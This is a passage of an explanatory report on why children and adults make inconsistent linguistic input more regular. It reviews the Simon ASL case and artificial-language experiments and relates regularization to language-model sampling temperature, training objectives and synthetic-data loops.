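# Why learners make patterns more regular than their data, and what this means for language models

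## What it means to sharpen a pattern

Most people who learn a language end up using it much as their teachers did. But some teachers are inconsistent, saying the same thing in different ways with nothing in the situation to explain the choice. Their learners sometimes reproduce the inconsistency and sometimes make the pattern more consistent, which linguists and psychologists call regularization. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn from examples that vary, some of which are now the output of earlier models. The question of whether learners regularize, which researchers used to ask about children, therefore applies to language models too.

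The best-known human case is a deaf boy whom researchers call Simon. His parents, also deaf, both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15, and they were his only source of it. Like most people who learn a language late, they made inconsistent errors. In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) tested Simon at age 7 on ASL morphology, the parts of a sign that carry separate pieces of meaning, such as the handshape that indicates what sort of object is moving. Simon signed much more regularly than either parent, and on most items he did as well as a comparison group of eight children of native signers.

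Simon seems to have picked out the form his parents used most often and used it even more often than they did. His parents were right roughly 65% to 75% of the time on the parts of a sign that show how and where something moves, and Simon was about 20 points better, according to *When learners surpass their models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014), a mathematical paper with the same title as the earlier study.

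The best evidence that Simon had not simply picked up correct ASL from somebody else is that he adopted his parents' most common handshape for vehicles, which was not the standard ASL one. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, write that he used his parents' most frequent forms "almost categorically" and this wrong handshape consistently. That is too strong for the vehicle sign. According to figures that Mandelshtam and Komarova take from the original study, his father used the handshape 67% of the time, his mother 47% and Simon 73%. If he saw both parents equally, he saw it 57% of the time, so he did use it more often than he saw it, but not consistently. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, also mention that he never fully regularized the handshapes that linguists call classifiers, although he was still more consistent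 with them than his parents.

The sign for an airplane is a stranger case, because Simon got it right 67% of the time although his parents averaged only about 28% (44% for his father and 11% for his mother). A learner can favor a form that most of the input contradicts if it is still the most common form, which happens when the errors are scattered over several rarer ones.

One child is weak evidence for a theory, but there are a few similar cases. Hudson Kam and Newport report a similar outcome in three other deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late. They also point to Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea that began as a means of contact between adults. The first children to grow up with it spoke it more predictably than the adults they learned it from. Researchers still disagree about how much children drive the growth of such languages, as Austin, Schuler and colleagues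 acknowledge in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (2021).

### Matching and maximizing

Some of the vocabulary for describing what Simon did comes from experiments that psychologists ran from the 1950s to the 1970s, in which people watched two lights that flashed one at a time and tried to predict each flash. Suppose light A flashes 70% of the time and light B 30%, in random order. After very little practice, most adults guess A on about 70% of trials and B on about 30%. This is called probability matching, which means producing each option about as often as it occurred in the input.

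As a way of guessing right, it is poor. The guesses and the flashes are independent, so a matcher is right when both happen to be A or both happen to be B:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

Maximizing means always producing the most frequent option. If A occurs on 70% of trials, someone who says A every time is right on 70% of them. For a light that flashes with probability p between one half and one, maximizing is more accurate than matching by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is 12 percentage points when p is 0.7. Overmatching falls between matching and maximizing. People who overmatch choose the more common option more often than it occurs, but not always. Adults do this more when there are more options. Hudson Kam and Newport cite an experiment with three lights in which people overmatched, and a similar one in which half the adults chose the most common option at least 90% of the time.

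Speaking a language is a different task from guessing lights, though, because children aren't scored on how well they predict a parent's next words. If the aim is to reproduce the source faithfully, a learner who matches its frequencies does so, while one who always picks the most common option distorts them, even though that can be a good way to predict.

Regularization covers more than maximizing. A learner who hears one form 60% of the time and another 40%, and always uses the 40% form, has regularized completely. Austin and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with artificial languages, most children settled on some kind of rule, but not all of them based it on the majority form. "Sharpening" is the better word for the narrower effect, in people or in models, of making likely options more likely and unlikely ones less likely than in the source, so a child who settles on the minority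 form has regularized without sharpening.

A learner need not have any liking for order to sharpen a pattern. Mandelshtam and Komarova describe an imaginary learner with L counters in two piles, one for each form of some rule. The learner uses each form in proportion to its pile. Whenever the source uses form 1, one counter moves from pile 2 to pile 1, unless pile 2 is already empty; whenever the source uses form 2, a counter moves the other way. If the source uses form 1 with probability p, and λ stands for p/(1 − p), then in the long run the chance of finding i counters in pile 1 is proportional to λ to the power i. Averaging over all the possible sizes of the pile gives the learner's expected use of form 1:

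P = 1 + (1/L) × [ (L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1) ]

With a single counter, the learner repeats the last form it met, and so matches the source. With more counters, it uses the more common form more often than the source does. When the source uses form 1 60% of the time, the formula gives about 72% for five counters and 81% for ten. As the number of counters grows, the figure approaches 100%, which is maximizing, but the learner takes longer to settle. Regular output is therefore weak evidence for an inborn expectation of regularity, though this doesn't establish that Simon learned this way. The fit to his averages is, in the paper's phrase, "roughly in the ball park".

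### Measuring how predictable a choice is

To compare learners, researchers usually measure how variable a pattern is by its entropy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy in bits is minus the sum of each p multiplied by its logarithm to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. Regularization lowers entropy. For example, a speaker who uses two forms 60% and 40% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits, nearly that of the coin, and a learner who changes the split to 90% and 10% reduces it to 0.47 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which form is more common, so a 10/90 split has the same entropy as a 90/10 split.

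It also matters what the observer is allowed to know, because much variation in ordinary language can be predicted from context. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Glasgow speech, where the last sound of "cat" may be a t or a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". The choice depends on what follows the word, how formal the occasion is, and the speaker's class and age. Variation that context predicts, fully or in part, is called conditioned. Unconditioned variation, which is what Simon's parents supplied, has no such predictor. Smith and colleagues describe truly unconditioned variation as rare or absent in natural languages.

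An invented language with five equally common nouns and two plural markers shows the difference. In one version, every noun takes the first marker 60% of the time and the second 40%, at random. In another, three of the nouns always take the first marker and two always take the second. Across the whole language, both versions have a 60/40 split and a marker entropy of 0.97 bits. But in the fixed version the noun determines the marker, so the entropy of the marker given the noun is zero. A learner who turned the random version into the fixed one would have thoroughly regularized the language without changing the overall frequencies, and an experimenter who looked only at totals would miss it.

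Children tend to treat the two sorts of variation differently. Hudson Kam and Newport cite several studies of children who correctly learned the structured variation around them, and Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children do not always regularize when a pattern is probabilistic.

"Regularization" means different things in machine learning and linguistics. In machine learning, it usually means a technique that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, for example by adding a penalty for large internal numbers. These techniques don't necessarily make the model's output more consistent. One of them, entropy regularization, rewards a system for keeping its choices unpredictable, which is nearly the opposite of what linguists mean by the word. In the rest of this report, "regularization" has only the linguistic meaning.

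### How a language model learns and produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A much simpler procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and passes the longer text back to the model.

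Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities before a token is sampled, most commonly with a setting called temperature. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler gets closer to always picking the most likely token. A model can therefore learn the probabilities in its source accurately and still maximize in its output, so anyone testing a model for sharpening has to know the temperature.

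The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise that probability. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose that in some context one word follows 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the choice and the lowest average loss possible. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has an average loss of 1.42 bits, because its loss is high each time the rarer word appears.

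The pretraining loss favours matching, whereas the game with the lights favours maximizing because it counts correct guesses. An ideal pretrained model sampled at a temperature of 1 would therefore be a probability matcher. Real models have limited capacity and see some contexts only a few times, so how close they come to matching is an empirical question.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen text, such as good answers to users' questions. The loss is usually the same, so the model moves towards the frequencies in the new set.

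Preference training teaches a model to produce responses that people, or other models, judge to be better, rather than to reproduce the frequencies in its data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model. With either method, if raters prefer one of two acceptable phrasings 60% of the time, the model scores best by using it every time. Developers usually add a constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, and the strength of that constraint greatly affects how often the model uses the preferred phrasing.

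Finally, developers train models on text that other models wrote. They may use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, or include machine-written text unintentionally, since the web now contains a good deal of it. When each new model learns from the text of earlier ones, the result is a synthetic-data loop. The new model usually sees only the text, not the probabilities behind it. Suppose the first model gives two forms probabilities of 60% and 40%, and its operator samples at a temperature of 0.5. The second model's training text then has a 69/31 split. If the second model matches that split perfectly and its operator uses the same temperature, the third model's training text has a split of about 84/16. All of this sharpening comes from how the models are sampled, and none from how they learn.

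In humans, too, the strength of a bias in one learner can differ from its effect as people learn from one another. Smith and colleagues argue that a weak bias in each person may build up into a strong effect when people learn in turn from one another (iterated learning), and that a strong bias may leave little trace when each person learns from many others whose quirks differ. Whether a single learner produces something sharper than its input and whether a pattern grows sharper as it passes down a chain of learners are therefore separate questions.

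## Experiments on children and adults learning inconsistent languages

Nobody recorded everything that Simon's parents signed to him, so researchers can compare his signing only with a sample of what he saw. With an invented language, the experimenter writes every sentence and can make one small part of the language vary at random. In their 2005 study, Hudson Kam and Newport did this with determiners, short words like "the" and "a". Their language had 36 nouns, 12 verbs, a word for "not" and two determiners. The verb came first, then the subject, then any object, and any determiner followed its noun.

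In the first experiment, 40 adult students imagined they were castaways who needed to learn an island's language. They watched six sessions of video, each just under half an hour long, and repeated every sentence they heard. The grammar was regular except for the determiners, which followed 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the nouns, depending on the group. The omissions were random, so the same sentence could have a determiner in one showing but not in the next. For the main test, each student watched a new scene, heard the verb and finished the sentence.

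On average, the students used determiners about as often as they had heard them. But an average of 60% could come from ten people who each use the determiner 60% of the time, or from six who always use it and four who never do, so Hudson Kam and Newport looked for a pattern in each person's sentences. Of the 27 students who heard an inconsistent language and learned enough nouns to take the test, 23 varied their use of determiners with no pattern that the researchers could find, three always left the determiner out, and one always put it in.

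The students' overall use of determiners looked like pure probability matching, but it had become partly conditioned on whether a noun had already come up in the test. They were more likely to use a determiner the second time a noun came up than the first, although nothing in the input connected determiners with repetition. In the 45% group, the gap was about 21 percentage points. They may have been borrowing from English, where a speaker introduces "a dog" and then talks about "the dog".

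### Children who dropped the determiner

For the second experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport cut the language down to 12 nouns, four verbs and one determiner, and called it Sillyspeak. The experimenter acted out the sentences with toys in six sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Of the 19 children who began, 15 learned enough words to finish, and their average age was about six years and four months. Eight adults had the same lessons. Some learners heard the determiner after every noun, and the others heard it after 60% of nouns.

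Of the seven children who heard the 60% version, one used the determiner with every noun, four never used it, and two varied. Of the four adults who heard it, two never used the determiner and two varied. The difference is modest, and the gap between children and adults within this experiment was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers compared the children with the adults from the first experiment, who had learned a larger language from videos. The 2005 evidence that children regularize more than adults therefore relies on a comparison between two different procedures.

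The four children who never used the determiner may have been following the majority pattern in their lessons. Although 60% of the nouns in the sentences they heard had a determiner, the experimenter always left it out in vocabulary drills. Counting those drills, only 35% of the nouns had one.

As Austin and colleagues point out, it is also hard to tell a child who has made a rule of leaving a word out from one who has not learned the word. Two of the eight children who heard the determiner after every noun in the sentences never used it either, which looks more like a failure to learn. But the children in the 60% group did know something about the determiner. When they rated new sentences by pointing at happy or sad faces, they gave those with a determiner in the right place an average of 3.5 out of 4. They gave an average of 2.5 both to sentences without a determiner and to sentences with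 the determiner before the noun, an order they had never heard. Adults who had heard the same language clearly preferred sentences with no determiner to sentences with a misplaced one.

### What it takes to make adults regularize

In their 2009 study, Hudson Kam and Newport imitated the way Simon's parents often replaced the right form with one of several wrong ones. Sixty adults learned a language much like the one in the first 2005 experiment, this time over eight sessions. Each of its two noun classes had a main determiner, which followed 60% of the nouns in that class. For one group of learners, the other 40% were bare. For the other four groups, those nouns took one of 2, 4, 8 or 16 other determiners, depending on the group, all equally common.

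Everyone heard the main form equally often, but the choice of determiner became much harder to predict as the number of rivals grew. The entropy of that choice was 0.97 bits when the alternative was a bare noun, and 2.57 bits with 16 rivals. Adults who heard bare nouns used the main form about as often as they had heard it, as in 2005. Those who heard a few rivals used it slightly more often than they had heard it, and those who heard 16 rivals used it almost 90% of the time.

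Adults can evidently make a pattern much more regular, but few of them turned the main form into a strict rule, even when it had 16 alternatives. When they didn't use the main form, many kept to one or two favourite alternatives, which differed from person to person. They had noticed the rare forms, because they rated sentences containing those forms well above kinds of sentence they had never heard.

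Sixteen is also a lot of competing determiners. Hudson Kam and Newport note that Tok Pisin once had five competing ways to mark an action as continuing, and adults in the experiment who heard about five determiners were only slightly more regular than what they had heard. The researchers conclude that adults are unlikely to be the main source of regularity in new languages.

Each of the 16 other determiners was rare as well as unpredictable, so the adults might have neglected them only because they seldom heard them. The second experiment of 2009 tested this with 11 adults. The language had the same 18 determiners with almost the same frequencies, but any given noun always took the same determiner. One common determiner went with 11 nouns and the other with nine, while each of the 16 rare ones went with only one.

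These adults made errors in only about 16% of their noun phrases, and when they made errors, they did not favour the two common determiners. So adults can learn many rare forms if something predicts them. The comparison is imperfect because it is between 11 students in Berkeley and 12 in Rochester, and the Berkeley students remembered more of the nouns. But the difference in how the two groups used determiners was large.

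### The patterns of individual children

The third experiment of 2009 used Sillyspeak again. Forty children began and 30 finished, with an average age of just under six. Seven of the ten who dropped out had learned too few nouns or could not produce a sentence, so the results describe the more successful learners. Sixteen adults also took part. Hudson Kam and Newport counted a learner as following a rule if all, or all but one, of the learner's noun phrases fitted it. The table shows how many learners followed each type of rule.

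| Determiners in the sentences they heard | Learners | Always used the main form | Never used a determiner | Followed another rule | Followed no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main form on every noun | 8 children | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 4 adults | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main form 60%, bare noun 40% | 7 children | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | 4 adults | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Main form 60%, two rivals 20% each | 8 children | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
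| | 4 adults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Main form 60%, four rivals 10% each | 7 children | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | 4 adults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The counts for the two languages without rivals are identical to those in the 2005 paper, for children and adults alike. The two papers may therefore describe the same people, in which case those groups don't independently confirm the earlier result. The groups that learned languages with rivals are new, and the contrast between children and adults is much clearer in them. A rule was followed by 14 of the 15 children and none of the eight adults.

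Among those who heard an inconsistent language, 19 of 22 children followed a rule, compared with two of 12 adults. Yet the average use of the main form did not differ reliably between children and adults. Averaging a child who always uses a form with one who never does gives a result that looks like matching the form's frequency in the input, so an experimenter who reported only the means would have concluded that age made no difference.

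Most adults in these experiments did not regularize inconsistent input unless there were very many alternatives, so the common claim that people regularize is too broad. Most children did, but in more varied ways than the usual summary suggests. Of the 22 children in the 2005 and 2009 studies, nine used one form in virtually all of their noun phrases, and one of those nine had picked a rival form. Eight others used no determiner at all, including four who had heard one after every noun in every sentence. Austin and colleagues write that the children took one of the forms and used it in virtually all of their noun phrases, though they qualify this later in the paper.

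A few children invented more elaborate patterns. One used an invented determiner, apparently a blend of the two competing ones, only in sentences with an object. Another used the main form after objects but never after subjects. These patterns look like grammatical rules, but Hudson Kam and Newport caution that the children could have been doing something simpler, such as putting a determiner on the last noun whenever there were two. Five of the 60 adults in the first 2009 experiment also made up rules, but theirs attached particular determiners to particular nouns.

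### The most common form need not be very common

Austin and colleagues made the task easier to try to get a clearer result from children. Their language had six nouns, all names of puppet animals, which the children learned partly through computer games. Every noun in every sentence took one of two determiners, "ka" or "po", so leaving the determiner out was no longer an option. One determiner appeared 67% of the time and the other 33%. Nine adults and fifteen children aged five and six learned this version.

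The adults used the more common determiner 67% of the time, and the children used it 86% of the time. On the last of the five days, 11 of the 15 children used it in all, or all but one, of their noun phrases. These results are much closer to the textbook picture than the 2009 results, and they suggest that some of the variation among the children in 2009 came from the difficulty of the language or from the option of using no determiner.

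Another 13 children and eight adults learned a version in which four of the nouns always took one determiner and two always took the other, so the overall split was still 67/33. The children used the common determiner 67% of the time, matching their input. On the last day they chose the right determiner about 86% of the time for the four nouns that took the common one and 81% for the two that took the rarer one. A determiner that makes up a third of the input is therefore common enough for a five-year-old to learn and use, if something predicts when it appears.

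The next experiment changed the random split to 60/40 and added a group of 16 older children, aged seven and eight. The younger children used the more common form 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the older children and 63% for the adults. On the last day, six of the 14 younger children followed a rule, but only one older child and no adults did. The difference between younger children and adults fell just short of statistical significance, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one before it. Still, children only a year or two older behaved surprisingly like adults.

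In the last experiment, the most common determiner followed only 40% of the nouns. A second followed 20%, and ten others followed 4% each. The 11 younger children used the most common determiner 81% of the time, about twice as often as they had heard it. The nine older children used it 49% of the time and the eight adults 45%. In the 60/40 language, the less common of the two determiners also had a 40% share, but the younger children used it no more than about 27% of the time. Whether a form was more common than its competitors therefore affected the younger children's use of it much more than its own frequency did.

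Austin and colleagues compare this with the case of Sarah, a deaf girl who learned ASL only from her hearing mother, whose own knowledge of it was limited. The mother produced the required parts of signs for movement about 15% of the time, and varied a great deal otherwise. At age ten, Sarah produced them 76% of the time.

Adults in this experiment heard 12 determiners and still used the main one only as often as they had heard it. This is puzzling because adults in the 2009 study who heard 16 competing determiners used the main one almost 90% of the time, after hearing it 60% of the time. Austin and colleagues mention two differences that might explain the result. The main determiner was less frequent in this experiment, and one of its competitors, at 20%, was much more frequent than the rest. Hearing many options is therefore not enough by itself to make adults use the main one more often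 than they heard it.

### Variation that children keep

Outside the laboratory, children learn a good deal of conditioned variation. *Acquiring variation in an artificial language* (Samara, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of 16 children aged three and four in Philadelphia, where people often drop the t at the end of words like "nest". The children's t-dropping already followed some of the adult patterns of sound and grammar, but it did not yet vary with how formal the occasion was.

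Natural speech makes it hard to tell what a child has learned about how speech differs between speakers. In one study that Samara and colleagues cite, parents used more standard pronunciations with daughters than with sons. A girl who sounds more standard than her brother may be matching how people speak to her, without having noticed any difference between the speech of men and women.

Samara and colleagues invented a language in which the choice of particle depended on the speaker. Each sentence contained an English noun followed by one of two meaningless particles. For example, "glim lion bup" meant that there were two lions. Thirty children aged five and six and 30 adults heard two cartoon characters, Henry and Katie, speak the language in four daily sessions of about 20 minutes. In the first experiment, Henry always used one particle and Katie always used the other. When the learners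 had to finish each character's sentences, the children chose the right particle 84% of the time and the adults 97%. Only 40% of the children could explain afterwards how Henry's and Katie's speech differed, but the rest also chose the right particle more often than chance.

As a group, these children learned the difference between the speakers, but a minority regularized, partly or wholly replacing that difference with a favourite particle. On the last day, 11 of the 30 children and none of the adults used one particle significantly more often than the other, although both were equally common in the input. Five of the 11 used only one particle.

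In real speech, speakers usually differ in degree, so in the second experiment Henry and Katie each used their own preferred particle 75% of the time, which made the task much harder. On the last day, the adults chose the speaker's preferred particle 62% of the time, but the children were no better than chance, at 53% over the two days of testing. When the children only had to choose between two ready-made sentences, they picked the more suitable one 56% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance, so they had noticed something about the speakers that they couldn't use when they spoke.

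Instead, 18 of the 30 children used one particle significantly more often than the other on the last day, though only five of those used it every time. The two particles were equally common overall, so these children had regularized the language without a majority to exaggerate.

Some of the adults regularized the language in a different way. They used particular particles with particular nouns more often than chance would explain, although nothing in the input linked particles to nouns. Of the 30 adults, 15 did this on the first day and nine on the last. None favoured one particle overall on the last day.

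Children can also regularize a form less when the context only partly predicts it, even if they have not learned how the context affects it. In a 2015 study by Hudson Kam, described by both Samara and colleagues and Austin and colleagues, children learned a language with a determiner after 75% of subjects and 25% of objects. They regularized the determiner less than children who learned a language in which it appeared at random. But they did not use it more with subjects than with objects, and some seemed to use it more in sentences that had no object. Children who keep some variation have therefore not necessarily understood what controls it.

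Samara and colleagues used English nouns partly because of a 2011 experiment by Wonnacott, in which six-year-olds learned a similar language with one particle more common than the other. Those children regularized measurably, but most did not come close to using one particle all the time. Five- and six-year-olds can thus seem to follow a strict rule or to match the proportions they hear with a slight bias, depending on the language they learn and how much of it is new to them.

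All of these experiments also tested learners after little exposure. The children who learned Sillyspeak had between one and two hours of lessons, and even the adults who heard 16 rival forms had less than four. Some results suggest that regularization weakens with more exposure. In the second experiment by Samara and colleagues, the number of children who favoured one particle fell from 23 on the first day to 18 on the fourth. In the last experiment by Austin and colleagues, the younger children also used the leading form less often as the three days of testing went on, although there was no such change in the first of the Austin experiments.

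English-speaking children often apply the regular past tense to irregular verbs. They eventually stop because they repeatedly hear each verb's irregular form. A random pattern has nothing comparable for them to learn. Simon was still more consistent than his parents after seven years of watching them sign.

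## Experiments on why people regularize

A learner who hears several forms but uses only one may never have stored the others, or may have stored them but not produced them. Much of the research on why people regularize tries to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Limited memory

In 1990 Newport proposed that children learn languages well partly because they remember less of what they hear. Under this "Less is More" hypothesis, people with limited memory have trouble storing and retrieving rare or inconsistent forms, so they use the common ones instead. That would explain why children regularize more than adults, and why adults start to regularize when they have 16 rival determiners to remember.

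Some support comes from two experiments outside language, both cited in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2019). In the first, from 1997, people who could remember fewer digits overestimated the most common outcome, while people with better memories did not. In the second, from 2003, people made predictions among eight options, and those with less working memory were less likely to consider the rare ones.

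People with poor memories may differ from others in many ways, so burdening the memory of some learners and not others is more informative. Perfors did this in 2012 with adults learning an artificial language. None of the seven versions of the burden she tried made them regularize more. The burden did affect learning, since people with a second task learned the vocabulary less well, according to Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024), in *Predictability and Variation in Language Are Differentially Affected by Learning and Production*.

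Forgetting alone does not favour the common form. Suppose someone hears one form six times and another four times, then forgets half of the ten examples at random. On average, three examples of the first form and two of the second remain, which is the same ratio. Perfors argued that forgetting makes a pattern more regular only if the learner forgets the rare form disproportionately or already expects regularity. Smith and colleagues reviewed this work and thought memory limits were unlikely to be the main reason people regularize.

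Perfors burdened people's memory only while they were learning, so her results count against the idea that people fail to store the rare forms. They provide little evidence about whether people have trouble retrieving those forms later.

### Knowing a form but not saying it

In the experiments on inconsistent languages, adults who seldom said the rare determiners still recognized them. Difficulty retrieving words also seems to contribute to regularization. When Hudson Kam and Chang made it easier for adults to produce sentences in a 2009 test, the adults matched their input more closely.

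Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), in *When regularization gets it wrong*, compared what six-year-olds say with what they choose when they hear both options. The children learned to talk about puppets the way a stuffed chicken did, using sentences with an invented verb, one of two invented words ("dax" or "po"), and an English noun. One of these two words went with three female puppets and the other with three male ones. Each word also went with an object, either a book or a ball. One word came up twice as often as the other.

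Twenty adults chose correctly between "dax" and "po" 99% of the time for familiar puppets and 90% of the time for new ones, whose sex determined the right word. Twenty children chose correctly 59% and 50% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. The children could tell male puppets from female ones, since eight other six-year-olds did so perfectly and called each puppet "he" or "she" correctly, but they hadn't noticed that a puppet's sex determined which word to use.

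Seventeen of the 20 children used one word in more than 69% of their sentences. Seven used only the more common word, and six favoured the less common one. As in Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments, these individual patterns were not visible in the average. As a group, the children used the more common word 63% of the time, close to the 67% they had heard.

Another 20 children had the same lessons, but in their test the experimenter said two versions of each sentence and asked which one the chicken would say. None of these children chose either word more than 69% of the time. That alone is weak evidence that they knew the language used both words, because children who guessed would also have split their choices about evenly. But they were right 67% of the time for familiar puppets, significantly better than the children who had to speak, so they had learned more than the first group's sentences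 would suggest.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition priming, in which saying a word makes it easier to retrieve the next time. A child who is unsure of the rule and has just said "dax" can easily say it again and has no strong reason to look for another word. The researchers expect children to do this less as they learn what determines which word to use, since otherwise natural languages would be far more regular than they are.

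If people regularize because they have trouble retrieving forms, burdening memory during speech should increase regularization, even though burdening it during learning does not. Hudson Kam tested this in 2019 with adults learning a fairly complex language. A second task during learning again made no difference, but one during production seemed to make people more likely to settle on one form for each noun. Keogh and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as preliminary.

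Their own experiment used a much simpler language and 173 adults. The language had six easy nouns, such as "buzzo" for a bee, and two plural markers, "mej" and "huv", one of which appeared 62.5% of the time. In the random version, every noun had this split. In the predictable version, four nouns took the common marker seven times out of eight, and the other two took the rare one seven times out of eight. Some participants held three digits in memory during every learning trial, others did so during every production trial, and the rest had no extra task.

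The researchers measured the entropy of the markers across the whole language, which started at 0.95 bits. They also measured the mutual information between nouns and markers, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the markers used with each noun. It shows how much of the variation the noun accounts for, and was zero in the random language and 0.41 bits in the predictable one.

Only the people who remembered digits while producing sentences reduced the overall variety of their markers. Entropy fell by about 0.12 bits in the random language and 0.06 in the predictable one, though the difference between the two languages was not reliable. This is good evidence for the production account, and for the idea that difficulty in retrieval affects predictable as well as random variation.

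The same experiment also provides the best evidence that production isn't the whole explanation. After the test, people estimated how often each noun had appeared with each marker. They did not underestimate the language's overall variety, but those who had learned the random version wrongly thought that particular nouns went with particular markers. One person estimated that four nouns always took the common marker, one always took the rare marker and one took both about equally. The language this person produced had an overall entropy of 0.94 bits, almost exactly that of the input, but the mutual information between nouns and markers was 0.85 bits instead of zero. Remembering digits during learning strengthened such patterns, but remembering them during production did not, which is hard to reconcile with Hudson Kam's preliminary result.

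The estimates may not accurately show what people learned, because people gave them after the production test. Some may have been remembering their own sentences rather than the ones they had studied. The effect of digits during learning is therefore a stronger reason to think that the false patterns began during learning.

Keogh and colleagues also built a model of how repetition priming could reduce variety. Each noun has an urn with, say, five balls for "mej" and three for "huv". The simulated speaker draws a ball, says the marker on it, and puts it back along with several extra balls of the same kind, then removes the same number at random to keep the total constant. In the best-fitting model, most speakers added no extra balls and most of the others added four, the maximum allowed. The digits therefore seem to have left most people unaffected and disrupted a few severely.

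A speaker who adds four balls after drawing "mej" has nine "mej" balls out of 12, or 75%, and removing four at random leaves that share unchanged on average. If the speaker draws "huv" instead, the share of "mej" is five out of 12, or about 42%. Speakers draw "mej" 62.5% of the time, so the average share of "mej" across many speakers is 0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 42%, which is still 62.5%. Priming of this kind pushes individuals towards one form or the other without making the common form more common in the group. That fits the puppet experiment, where the group average stayed close to the input. It doesn't fit the younger children whom Austin and colleagues tested, who as a group used the common determiner much more often than they had heard it, so something else must have favoured the common form there.

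### Words, marbles and the number of things to track

Difficulty with memory or retrieval should affect more than language. In an earlier experiment, people reduced variation when they learned words and increased it when they learned about coin flips, but they had six objects to name and only one coin to track. To separate the effects of language and the number of items, Ferdinand and colleagues tested 512 adults online with either words or marbles, and with either one item or six.

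In the marble version, people watched ten marbles of two colours being drawn from a container, then showed what another ten draws would probably look like. In the word version, they saw an object named ten times with two invented names, then named it ten times themselves. The split ranged from five of each to ten of one. People with six items saw all six possible splits in mixed order, one for each container or object, while people with one item saw only one split. The average entropy was therefore 0.67 bits in all four conditions. The table shows how far entropy fell in people's responses, and the level the researchers calculated it would reach if people kept learning from one another.

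| What people learned | Entropy of what they saw (bits) | Entropy of what they produced | Projected entropy after many learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles from one container | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Marbles from six containers | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Names for one object | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Names for six objects | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With marbles from one container, people matched the variation they had seen. Using six containers reduced variation by 0.17 bits, and using words instead of marbles reduced it by 0.19 bits. Making both changes reduced it by 0.36 bits, the sum of the two, which suggests that the effects are independent.

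The participants then moved sliders to estimate the proportions behind what they had seen. Their estimates were less accurate when they had six items to remember, but they were not more regular than the input in any condition. In all four conditions, what people had produced was more regular than their estimates. Ferdinand and colleagues conclude that most regularization happens when people produce the data, not when they encode it. Here too the estimates came after production, but this order strengthens the conclusion, because people who confused their own answers with what they had seen would have given overly regular estimates.

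People sometimes regularized by favouring the rarer option. They did so in 150 of the 570 sets of answers that were more regular than the input, though this count includes some even splits in which neither option was rarer. They were somewhat more likely to favour the rarer option if it had appeared early on. Shifts towards the common option and towards the rarer one roughly cancelled out, so average use of the common option did not rise in any condition.

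The design leaves some doubts. The six-item tasks took about 11 and a half minutes and the one-item tasks less than four, so fatigue or boredom may explain part of the apparent effect of load. People may also have silently named the colours of the marbles, which would make that task partly linguistic. Moving a slider may also draw on more deliberate knowledge than making a series of quick choices.

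The experiment also doesn't show why words have the effect they do. Perfors found in 2016 that adults regularize more when they can attribute variation in an artificial language to errors, such as typing mistakes. They also regularize more when they use the language to communicate with another person, or wrongly believe they are. People may therefore treat words differently because of what they assume about speakers and listeners, rather than because they have a special mechanism for learning language.

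For the last column of the table, Ferdinand and colleagues calculated where a long chain of learners would settle if each person learned only from the one before. They set the probability that a learner would change one split into another to the share of people who did so in the experiment. Drawing marbles from six containers and naming one object had almost the same effect on a single learner, but a chain of people naming one object would be completely regular about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the marbles. Names for one object also end up more regular than names for six objects, although a single learner regularizes more with six.

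The reason is that once a chain has lost all its variation, it has almost no way to regain it. Nobody who saw one object with the same name ten times ever used the other name. In the calculation, variation can return only because the researchers added a small probability to every possible change, including those they never observed. Without that addition, the projected entropy for one object would be zero. How much a typical learner regularizes is therefore a poor guide to where a chain will end, which also depends on how often learners bring back a lost form.

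### How many exceptions a rule can have

Learners also have to decide whether a pattern applies to words they have never met. An English-speaking child who hears "wug" for the first time will say "two wugs", but children almost never copy "sing" and "sang" to make "gling" into "glang". The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact limit on the number of exceptions a rule can have before learners stop extending it to new words. As Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it, a rule that could apply to N items is productive only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies:

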